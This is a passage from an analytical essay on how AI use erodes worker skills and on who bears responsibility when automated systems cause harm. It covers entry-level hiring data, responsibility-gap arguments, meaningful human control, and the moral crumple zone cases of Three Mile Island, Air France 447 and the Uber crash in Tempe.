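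The tutor therefore avoided the harm, but although pupils did far better in practice with it, they did not do measurably better in the exam. A manager who judges trainees by the work they produce with AI could likewise misjudge how much they have learned. The pupils didn't realise that the plain chatbot had held them back. That chatbot solved only about half of the problems correctly, so its wrong answers may have caused some of the harm. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, which largely removes that source of harm but also gives pupils less reason to work anything out for themselves.

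In workplaces, a machine can keep trainees from learning even if they never use it themselves. Matt Beane (2019) studied trainee surgeons in American hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees take part. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can operate alone from a console, so the trainees mostly watched. The few who became skilled had practiced in other ways, such as on simulators or by operating with less supervision than they were supposed to have.

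### The Missing Junior Loop and the Codifier's Curse

Catalini and colleagues include loss of skill in their model of an economy where checking the machines is the scarce task. In the model, people build up a stock of expertise by doing routine work. If firms automate beginners' routine work, fewer people become experts who could later check the machines. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators monitoring automatic plants relied on manual skills that later generations would not have.

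The delay makes the loop hard to notice. Suppose a profession recruits 20 people a year, who need five years to become experts and then work for another 25. It has 500 experts. If recruitment drops to 10 a year, the number of experts stays at 500 for five years. Then 20 experts retire each year and only 10 replace them, so after another 25 years the profession has 250. Firms that increased recruitment again when they first ran short would still wait five years for the first additional experts.

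A single firm has little reason to prevent this loss of skill. If it pays to train a beginner, that person can then leave for a competitor, so each firm would rather hire experts trained elsewhere.

The Codifier's Curse affects people who are already experts. To make AI systems useful, firms ask experienced staff to correct the systems' answers, label difficult cases and write down how they make decisions. Each expert gains by doing this, since the work is paid and a colleague would probably do it if they refused, but together the experts supply the data used to train their replacements.

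The two processes partly offset each other, though. If experts pass on everything they know, machines can do the checking too, and a shortage of human experts matters less. The danger arises when machines have learned enough to take over beginners' work but not enough to recognise an unusual case. Written knowledge can also help train people, and Catalini and colleagues expect practice with AI to shorten the time it takes to master a field. Their model doesn't establish which effect is larger.

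### Entry-level jobs in 2025 and 2026

Payroll records fit the first step of the loop, although economists disagree about the cause. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) analysed data up to July 2025 from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The decline occurred mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than as an aid.

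Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom. The researchers allowed for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally, but not of one that leads firms to cut junior programmers first, as a hiring freeze would.

Other data show smaller effects or none. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, ruling out average changes of more than about 2%. But an average over all workers can miss a fall among beginners, and a comparison of existing staff leaves out people who were never hired. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, used an American household survey and found no clear rise in unemployment in occupations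 exposed to AI. They also found that young people were starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Wilmers and colleagues, in their study of Anthropic's staff, also found that juniors made up a falling share of technical hires.

These figures make it likely that some firms are hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. They don't yet show a shortage of experts, which would take years to appear. Because they count jobs, they also don't show whether beginners are becoming less skilled. Graduates whom no software company hires may learn to program elsewhere, and those who are hired may learn less than their predecessors did.

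### Whether the loss matters

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few people regret being unable to shoe a horse, for example. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues list cursive handwriting and shifting gears manually as skills that technology has made obsolete, and point out that maintaining such skills takes time away from learning more useful ones. To show that a particular loss is harmful, one has to show that someone will need the skill again, that the machine will fail in a way that requires a person to step in, and that people can't get the practice in some other way.

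Navigation by the stars is a hard case for the first premise. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching it when satellite navigation seemed to make it obsolete, then brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt the satellites. The need had returned, but the gap did little damage because books and teachers were still available. How quickly people can relearn a skill therefore matters as much as whether they will need it. The accounting firm could rebuild its knowledge at a price, but a flight crew with false airspeed readings has no time to relearn a skill before using it.

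People don't need to keep the skill of running a machine by hand if the machine can stop safely when it fails. Passengers in a stuck lift wait for a technician, and nobody needs the old lift attendant's skill with the lever. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its pilots still need to know how to fly it by hand. Many office systems are more like the lift. For example, an insurer whose AI agents break down can pay food claims a week late.

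Even when people will need the skill, keeping it up may cost too much. Suppose 100 employees each practise one day a year, at 300 dollars a day, and an outage would cost 500,000 dollars more if they had lost their skills. The practice costs 30,000 dollars a year, so it pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an outage is above 6%. The failures that justify practice are often too rare for anyone to estimate their probability this precisely, and managers then tend to treat that probability as zero.

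The best reply to the argument that automation makes skills obsolete is that people still need some of them to judge the machine's work. A claims employee who has forgotten how to assess a claim may approve a bad summary even when the system is working normally. This reply applies only where judging the work requires the same knowledge as doing it, as in debugging.

Losing skill may hurt a worker even if it doesn't hurt the employer. An insurance assessor whose skill has faded is worth less to other insurers and has less power to bargain with their current one.

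*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes that, before automating a job, a firm score it from 0 to 1 for the potential loss of knowledge that people can't easily write down. The score combines how hard the knowledge is to record, how hard the loss would be to reverse, and how much errors would cost. A job that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person. One example in the paper, a senior role with five years' experience, high expert judgement and costly errors, scores about 0.56 and so passes this test for automation. But the method also assumes that the risk rises by 0.03 a year as people lose practice, which would take the same role past the limit within five years. Specialists at one bank's AI laboratory set the weights and the limit by judgement, so the score is useful mainly for making managers state their assumptions.

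### Remedies and their evidence

Simulators let people safely practise handling rare failures, but this practice doesn't always help. In the 747 study, pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect this is because the training covers only a few familiar failures. An experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) supports this explanation. Pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable problems coped better with a new surprise than those who had practised the same skills in a predictable order.

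Practice also has to be frequent. In a trial by Anderson and colleagues (2019), hospital staff practised resuscitation on a dummy at different intervals. After a year, 58% of those who had practised monthly performed it excellently, compared with 26% of those who had practised every three months and 15% of those who had practised once a year. Other skills will need different intervals, but yearly practice is probably too little for any skill that fades as fast as this one.

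Scheduled manual work is cheaper than a simulator because it produces something useful. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI off, and want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. Measuring is a good idea in any case, since it could warn of a decline in skill, and the accounting firm had no such warning. Manual work is less certain to protect skill. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, frequent manual work didn't prevent it. In the Japanese hospital, where doctors also worked both with and without AI, detection without AI didn't decline. Testing this remedy would require assigning doctors at random to different amounts of manual work, which neither study did.

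Rotation moves people between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to reduce both fatigue and dependence on the machine, but report no measurements of its effect on skill. In a small office, it could leave everyone with too little practice at anything. If five employees take week-long turns handling claims manually, each gets about ten weeks of practice a year, in blocks a month apart. With fifty employees, each gets one week.

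People can also attempt a task before they see the machine's answer. Research on teaching gives some reason to expect this to work. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies and found that students who tried to solve problems before receiving instruction understood the topic better than those who received instruction first, by about 0.36 standard deviations. Those studies covered lessons rather than jobs, and the students had a teacher who could explain their mistakes afterwards. An AI tool that only displays the right answer might help less.

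Mitchell and colleagues also propose a milder version, in which users choose whether and when to see the AI's output. Users can then still work unaided, but those under the most time pressure are the least likely to do so. The Turkish experiment suggests instead designing the tool to make users do some of the work, by giving hints rather than answers. Hints would be a nuisance for an experienced employee who just needs a result, so a firm might use such a tool for trainees and give everyone else the answer.

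## Control, responsibility and the responsibility gap

A claims employee who has forgotten how to assess a claim may still have to answer for every payment they approve. Whether that is fair depends on what "answer for" means. People use "responsible" for several relations between a person and a harm, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, they often confuse responsibility with legal liability.

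### Five kinds of responsibility

A person causes a harm if it wouldn't have happened without something they did or failed to do. They have a duty if their role or a promise requires something of them, such as checking each claim before payment. They are accountable if they have to explain what they did and bear the consequences. They deserve blame if they did something wrong and have no adequate excuse. They are legally liable if a court can make them pay compensation or punish them.

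One person can have some of these without the others. The table applies them to an employee who approves payments proposed by AI agents, in a country where the employer normally pays for mistakes its staff make at work.

| What happens | Caused harm | Had a duty | Accountable | Deserves blame | Legally liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary reports a storm that never happened. The employee can't check this, and the company pays a fraudster | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Usually not |
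| The employee sees a television listed as spoiled food and approves the claim to save time | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| The employee does the same, but the bank blocks the payment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A software fault pays fifty claims overnight. The employee is the named owner of the process but had no duty to watch it at night | No | No | Yes | No | No |

An employee who carelessly sends a payment that the bank then blocks deserves blame, even though nobody lost anything. Philosophers disagree about whether the employee would deserve more blame if the payment had gone through, a puzzle known as moral luck.

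The owner of the overnight process is accountable without having done anything. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) explains how this can happen, using the work of the political scientist Mark Bovens. Bovens described accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question, judge and sometimes penalise them. An organisation may make someone accountable because they can explain the process, hold a senior post or have the money to pay compensation. The claims employee answers to a manager, while the insurer answers to customers and regulators, and these forums may judge the same payment differently.

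### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have recognised two main excuses, compulsion and ignorance. A person therefore deserves blame only if they could have acted otherwise (control) and knew, or should have known, what they were doing (knowledge).

In organisations, responsibility depends largely on what people should have known. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues that ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An executive who rewards a drilling team for speed can't foresee which safety procedure the team will skip, but should expect mistakes of that kind.

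Thompson is equally strict with officials who claim they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose the options. Aristotle's example is a sea captain in a storm who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain isn't to blame for the storm but is still responsible for the choice. Likewise, an employee with an impossible quota isn't to blame for the quota, but may be to blame for reading the small claims and approving the large ones unread.

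A person can also meet both conditions some time before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but could have decided not to drink. Philosophers call this tracing, because it follows responsibility back to an earlier choice.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* by comparing ordinary machines with machines that learn. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. For a more complicated machine, an operating manual describes how the machine will behave, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility.

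Sometimes nobody is responsible even for an ordinary machine. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars with a delay of 20 minutes, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm, society simply bears the cost. Matthias thought that learning machines would make such cases common. The full argument, including a step about the machine that Sparrow added, runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known what it would do.
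2. The operator could not control or foresee the harmful act, because it resulted from what the machine had learned.
3. The maker could not control or foresee it either, because the machine had changed since leaving the factory.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest average waiting time, but can't predict what it will do for a given passenger on a given day. Such a system learns partly by making errors, so the programmer can't just remove them.

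*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applied the argument to war and considered whether the machine itself could be responsible. In its example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they could not predict what it would decide after learning from experience. The commanding officer ordered the mission but did not choose the target.

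Putting the aircraft on trial would make sense only if people could punish it. Sparrow argues that people can punish only a being that can suffer, and whose suffering would matter morally if it were innocent. An aircraft that met these conditions would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier. Machines may therefore spend a long time in the position of child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but can't be held fully responsible for what they do.

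Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society can't do without learning machines and must change its moral practice and laws.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to drop the requirement as combat speeds up. Approval also wouldn't help much if a pilot gave it because software had labelled an aircraft as hostile. An employee who approves a payment based on an agent's summary is in the same position.

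The argument is weakest where it infers that the maker is blameless because the system's acts are unpredictable. People are responsible for the risks they take even when they don't know exactly what will happen, as when someone settles an important question by tossing a coin. The lift's manufacturer couldn't foresee which passenger would be stranded, but could foresee that somebody might be. If one passenger in a thousand waits an extra half hour, the average wait rises by less than two seconds, so a system designed to minimise the average will do little to prevent such delays. The manufacturer could have set a maximum wait.

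The argument also fits many current AI agents less closely than it fits Matthias's lift, because developers finish training the underlying model before release. They still can't predict every action, since users give agents tasks and documents that nobody tested. But they can measure how often the agents fail, so they have some of the knowledge that blame requires.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that whoever decides to deploy the machine is responsible for what it does. According to Sparrow, armies preferred this view. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and remains responsible when they do. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues similarly that commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and means of attack will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can act as intended, and that a commander who uses one elsewhere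 will be culpable. Even Schieman, in a paper on the alleged gap, grants that people who let lethal robots loose will obviously bear some responsibility for what the robots do.

Sparrow answers that this treats a supposedly smart weapon like a dumb one, and that the more the machine itself chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. But the officer can be to blame for taking the risk rather than for the choice of target. Using a weapon that hits the wrong people in one attack out of five would normally be reckless. If the rate were one in ten thousand and every alternative were worse, the officer might deserve no blame when an attack did hit the wrong people. The reply therefore covers reckless and careless deployment, but not some of the harms that follow from a reasonable decision.

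Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but can't be responsible for them. If the weapon doesn't really decide, its acts result from the decisions of the people who built and used it. This is a strong objection to Sparrow, whose argument depends on the weapon having real autonomy, but a weaker one to Matthias, whose argument requires only that the machine be unpredictable.

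Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people who each control part of an operation. A general may be responsible for the rules of engagement, an officer for the mission, and an engineer for the tests. Blame can be shared this way if each person did something wrong within their own part, but no one is to blame if everyone did their job well.

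Another solution is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a war, but propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the machines do. A general with a career at stake might then insist on better testing. But signing a promise doesn't make someone guilty of an act they couldn't prevent, and a company could use the same arrangement to pay a junior employee to take the blame.

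A person can also answer for a harm without being guilty of it. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. Unlike a bystander, the driver will feel bound to respond, perhaps by explaining, apologising or offering help, and people would think badly of a driver who didn't. Cooper and colleagues allow that someone may be accountable for a harm they didn't do. The law often separates answering for a harm from being guilty of it too. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation without having been careless, while serious crimes usually require knowledge or intention.

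Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) therefore deny that there is a gap. They argue that if designers, manufacturers and regulators all acted properly, the harm is an accident and nobody should be blamed, but any who didn't are indirectly to blame. They think the important question is whether the machine meets an acceptable standard of risk. This is the most convincing reply for ordinary harms such as a wrong insurance payment. It is less satisfying for a killing in war, if Sparrow is right that the dead person's family is owed more than compensation and a statement that the risk was acceptable.

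The replies also address different problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguished four responsibility gaps, which Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, applies to rescue teams that use drone swarms. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain a decision to those affected, and in a public accountability gap, citizens get no explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. A blank cheque provides someone to answer questions, but that person may still be unable to explain a decision or prevent the next mistake.

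### Many hands

The responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, which is much older than learning machines. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they caused and whether they had an excuse, rather than holding the person at the top responsible for everything or holding the whole group responsible.

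In a typical case of many hands, investigators with a complete record of what every person did and knew could identify who was at fault, such as a manager who ignored a warning and an engineer who skipped a test. In a responsibility gap, nobody would meet the conditions for blame even if investigators had such a record.

When many people are involved, each also has a convenient excuse. An employee may say, "If I hadn't approved the payment, a colleague would have." Thompson points out that if this excuses one employee, it excuses every colleague too, and nobody is responsible. An act should therefore count as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same.

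Thompson concedes that this method has a limit, because the harm in a large disaster can be far greater than all the individual faults put together. The remedy is to make named people responsible for the design of the organisation, with a duty to look for weaknesses and correct them. They should be independent and know the organisation well, although these requirements can conflict, because insiders know the organisation but also have friends there. In a claims office, one such person might have to check every quarter whether the employees who approve payments still have time to read the evidence, and the company will know whom to blame if that person neglects the task.

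### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. The first is many hands, and the second is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard for which nobody has to answer. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. The fourth is ownership without liability, in which software companies keep their property rights but use licence terms to deny responsibility for harm.

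Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, applies the barriers to the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, managers, hospital staff and regulators all had a part in its use, and the deadly faults were software bugs. But people at the manufacturer had also decided to remove hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and they could explain that decision.

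Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, find that machine learning has raised the barriers. A company may build its product on a model that another company trained for general use, so the problem of many hands recurs within each component. Errors are also easier to excuse. If developers promise that a skin cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, they can dismiss the 60 errors expected in every 1,000 cases as normal for a statistical system. But a known error rate also means that the developers and the hospital know to expect errors. They may not know which patients the detector will misdiagnose, but they have decided that 60 errors are acceptable and should be able to explain why.

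Unlike a responsibility gap, these barriers can protect people who are plainly at fault. They result from how companies make and sell software rather than from the nature of software. Cooper and colleagues therefore regard tracing harm through a chain of reused models as a technical challenge that people can address. If they are right, many apparent gaps result from poor records, licence terms that protect the seller, and managers blaming the computer.

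### Meaningful human control

Another approach is to design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in about 2013, but didn't settle what made control meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the most influential answer. They first argue that being in the loop isn't enough for meaningful control, because a person may have too little information or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

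Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside and still be unable to go, so their behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but not to their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the way people decide, and derive two conditions from this.

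Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the facts or reasons were different, the system's behaviour would change accordingly. Good results so far don't prove that a system meets this requirement. In one well-known example, software distinguished photographs of wolves from those of huskies by checking for snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a fraud-detection agent that flagged claims by postcode might get good results for a year without responding to anything a claimant had done.

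Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to meet two conditions. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in this case, because no single person meets both conditions.

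Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A self-driving car in a separate lane, away from pedestrians, may be under meaningful human control although nobody is steering it, while a weapon may lack such control even if its operator presses a button for every shot.

### Two hundred approvals a day

An employee who approves 200 agent actions in an eight-hour day, such as payments, refunds and changes to customer records, has 2.4 minutes for each action without any breaks. If a proper check takes six minutes, the employee can check 80 actions and has to approve the other 120 unread, even before approval fatigue sets in.

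Tracking depends on what would happen if an action were wrong. An employee who picks actions to check at random would read 40% of the wrong ones, so at least 60% would get through unless something else stopped them. The employee's good intentions can't affect actions they never read, but the system may track the company's reasons by other means. For example, software that blocks any refund larger than the original payment responds to a good reason without involving the employee. Planted errors can therefore test the whole arrangement, not only the employee.

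Tracing requires the company to ask who understands both the agents and their own role. The employee probably knows they will have to answer for the payments, but may not know that the agents confuse customers with similar names. The developer may know this but assume that the employee catches the mistakes. If the manager has only seen a dashboard with a high approval rate, the company has the same gap as the army whose commanders were overconfident.

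The employee still has some duties. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users must check whether a system allows them to do what they ought to do. An employee who realises they can't read 200 requests should tell the manager. If the manager keeps the quota, responsibility for the unread approvals moves mostly to the manager, who designed the choice the employee faces. If the company still blames the employee, it is using them as a moral crumple zone.

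People could have more control if they approved fewer actions. The company might let the agents complete 150 small, reversible actions within tested limits and send the other 50 to the employee, who would then have nearly ten minutes for each. This would pass the tracing test if the manager who set the limits knew how often the agents fail within them and accepted responsibility for the result.

### Criticisms and attempts at measurement

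The account leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because it responds to the commander's bad reasons. Yet the tracking condition refers to relevant moral reasons, which might seem to rule this case out. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can apply it. The difference matters in an office, where an agent that delays valid insurance claims to save money tracks a greedy manager's reasons but not customers' reasons for buying insurance.

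The tracing condition may also be too easy to satisfy. It requires one person who is "in the position to understand" the system, and a company could claim that any manager with access to the manual qualifies. Longo cites a stricter list by Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024). An effective overseer, on their account, needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and fitting intentions. The employee with 200 approvals can refuse any action but has no time to use the information.

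Wood and Rebera doubt that software can do the tracking alone. They argue that people notice morally important features of a situation that nobody could write down as rules, and that if anyone could, developers would already have programmed them into the machine. But models that learn from examples also respond to features nobody wrote down. Whether they respond to the right ones has to be tested, and the results may differ between decisions about refunds and decisions about attacks.

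Longo reports another criticism, that control is incomplete unless people can contest what a system does. Operators should be able to challenge unreliable data, and the people the system affects should be able to challenge its purpose and its errors. These challenges can reveal problems that tracking tests miss. For example, a customer whose claim an agent has wrongly refused may be the first to know that the system is responding to the wrong facts.

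Researchers have begun to turn these ideas into measurements. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed properties that designers can check, including that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. A company could check this by listing what each employee must answer for beside what they can see, change and stop. Simeon Calvert and colleagues (2020) drew up ratings for automated driving that include how well drivers understand the car and their responsibility for it. Such ratings can expose a weak point, but they depend on the scorer's judgement.

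Karel van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) compared ways for people and AI to divide medical triage, the process of deciding which patients to treat first. According to Longo, the results suggest that people stayed more engaged, and decisions followed ethical guidelines better, when the AI advised them or took over delegated tasks than when it did the triage autonomously. The study comes closer to testing tracking because it compares decisions with a moral standard. But tracking also requires decisions to depart from the guidelines when a patient's case gives good reason to.

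## The moral crumple zone

A test of control can show who could have prevented a harm, but people may still blame someone else. The anthropologist Elish compares an operator blamed in this way to the crumple zone of a car.

Engineers design the front of a car to fold up in a crash, so that this crumple zone absorbs the impact and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure. The term deliberately reverses the purpose of a car's crumple zone, because here a person is sacrificed to protect the technology, which everyone else can go on regarding as sound.

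The definition requires that the operator had limited control and that people hold them more responsible than that control justifies. The claims employee who couldn't check a false storm report is in a moral crumple zone if the company dismisses them and keeps using the weather agent unchanged. The employee who knowingly approved a television as spoiled food is not, because they had enough control to justify the blame.

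### Scapegoats, sponges and gaps

A moral crumple zone differs from a scapegoat in who takes the blame and how they come to take it. Somebody usually picks a scapegoat, who can be anyone, even a person with no connection to the harm. A moral crumple zone is always the position next to the machine, and it can arise without anyone intending it. For example, a company creates one when its manual tells the driver to watch the road at all times, even if it hasn't hired a driver yet.

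Elish also calls operators "liability sponges" because they tend to absorb liability. The term describes what happens to the person, while "moral crumple zone" adds that the arrangement protects the technology. A general who accepts liability in advance for whatever an army's robots do is a liability sponge, but not a moral crumple zone if everybody knows who built the robots and investigators still examine the design.

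A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions for blame. It can lead to a moral crumple zone, in which people blame somebody anyway, because they want someone to answer for a death. But crumple zones also form without a gap, for example when an executive was plainly careless and an operator takes the blame instead.

Elish writes about how the public, mainly in America, perceives fault, not about legal liability. The two may be connected, because jurors and investigators read the news, and operators who believe an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights.

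### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were clearing a clogged pipe when they accidentally stopped the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The plant shut itself down as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup pumps started, but a test crew had left valves closed two days earlier, so their water couldn't get through.

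The control room had no gauge for the amount of water around the core. Operators had to infer it from the level in a connected tank, which stayed full while the core was losing water. An indicator light also misled them, because it went out when the plant sent the relief valve a signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

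In a front-page headline two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures." That is probably true, but the accident would also have been minor if the valve had closed or if a gauge had shown the water level, so the commission's statement doesn't single out the operators as the cause. The commission also found systemic problems at the plant and recommended better-designed control rooms.

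The operators made the last serious mistake, but other people had controlled the conditions they worked in. Managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and they had told staff to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Other people had also chosen the instruments the operators used.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. On this type of Airbus, the pilots' commands pass through computers, which normally override any that would make the aircraft stall. Without airspeed readings, the autopilot and this protection switched off at the same time.

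One pilot pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The two control sticks don't move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose made the warning start again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

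The French investigators gave several causes, including how the aircraft's systems informed the crew, what the crew did, and how they were trained. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control". CNN reported in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors. Air France had not yet replaced them on this aircraft.

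Elish traces this focus on the pilots partly to aviation rules. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and given the pilot final authority over it. Those regulations did not govern a French airliner over the Atlantic, but international rules also give the pilot final authority. Software has since taken over most of the control, but responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

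Certification reinforces this. Under the American approach that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot's failure counts as a malfunction, because nobody has certified the two together. The guide Elish cites covers small aeroplanes, so it illustrates how regulators think but doesn't describe how they approved this Airbus.

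The argument that the operators had limited control is weaker here than at Three Mile Island. More than a minute after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet and the crew could have recovered. Elish accepts that they had enough information, but argues that years of supervising automation, with little manual flying, had left them unable to use it. If lack of practice counts as lack of control, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided how much practice pilots should get. French courts later tried both Air France and Airbus for manslaughter.

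### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was looking down. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) reports that headlines first focused on Uber, then shifted within days to the distracted driver. Elish described the case before the investigations and court proceedings had ended.

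*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs what the software did. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist at different moments, and discarded her earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it never identified that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

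With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash. According to early findings quoted in KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, the system "is not designed to alert the operator". Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

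Uber had made the driver's job harder as well. Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each test car, one watching the road and one taking notes. Uber then gave both tasks to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

Vasquez's own failure was serious. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television show throughout the trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

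The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and neglect of automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. By law the NTSB investigates causes and doesn't assign fault, but readers can easily take "probable cause" to mean the party at fault. The NTSB's chairman described the crash as "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that hadn't put safety first, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

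Prosecutors charged only the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Fortune (2019) reported that a prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate Vasquez further. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said she had been reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone while the show played on another. They argued that, without a second employee in the car, an accident was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only".

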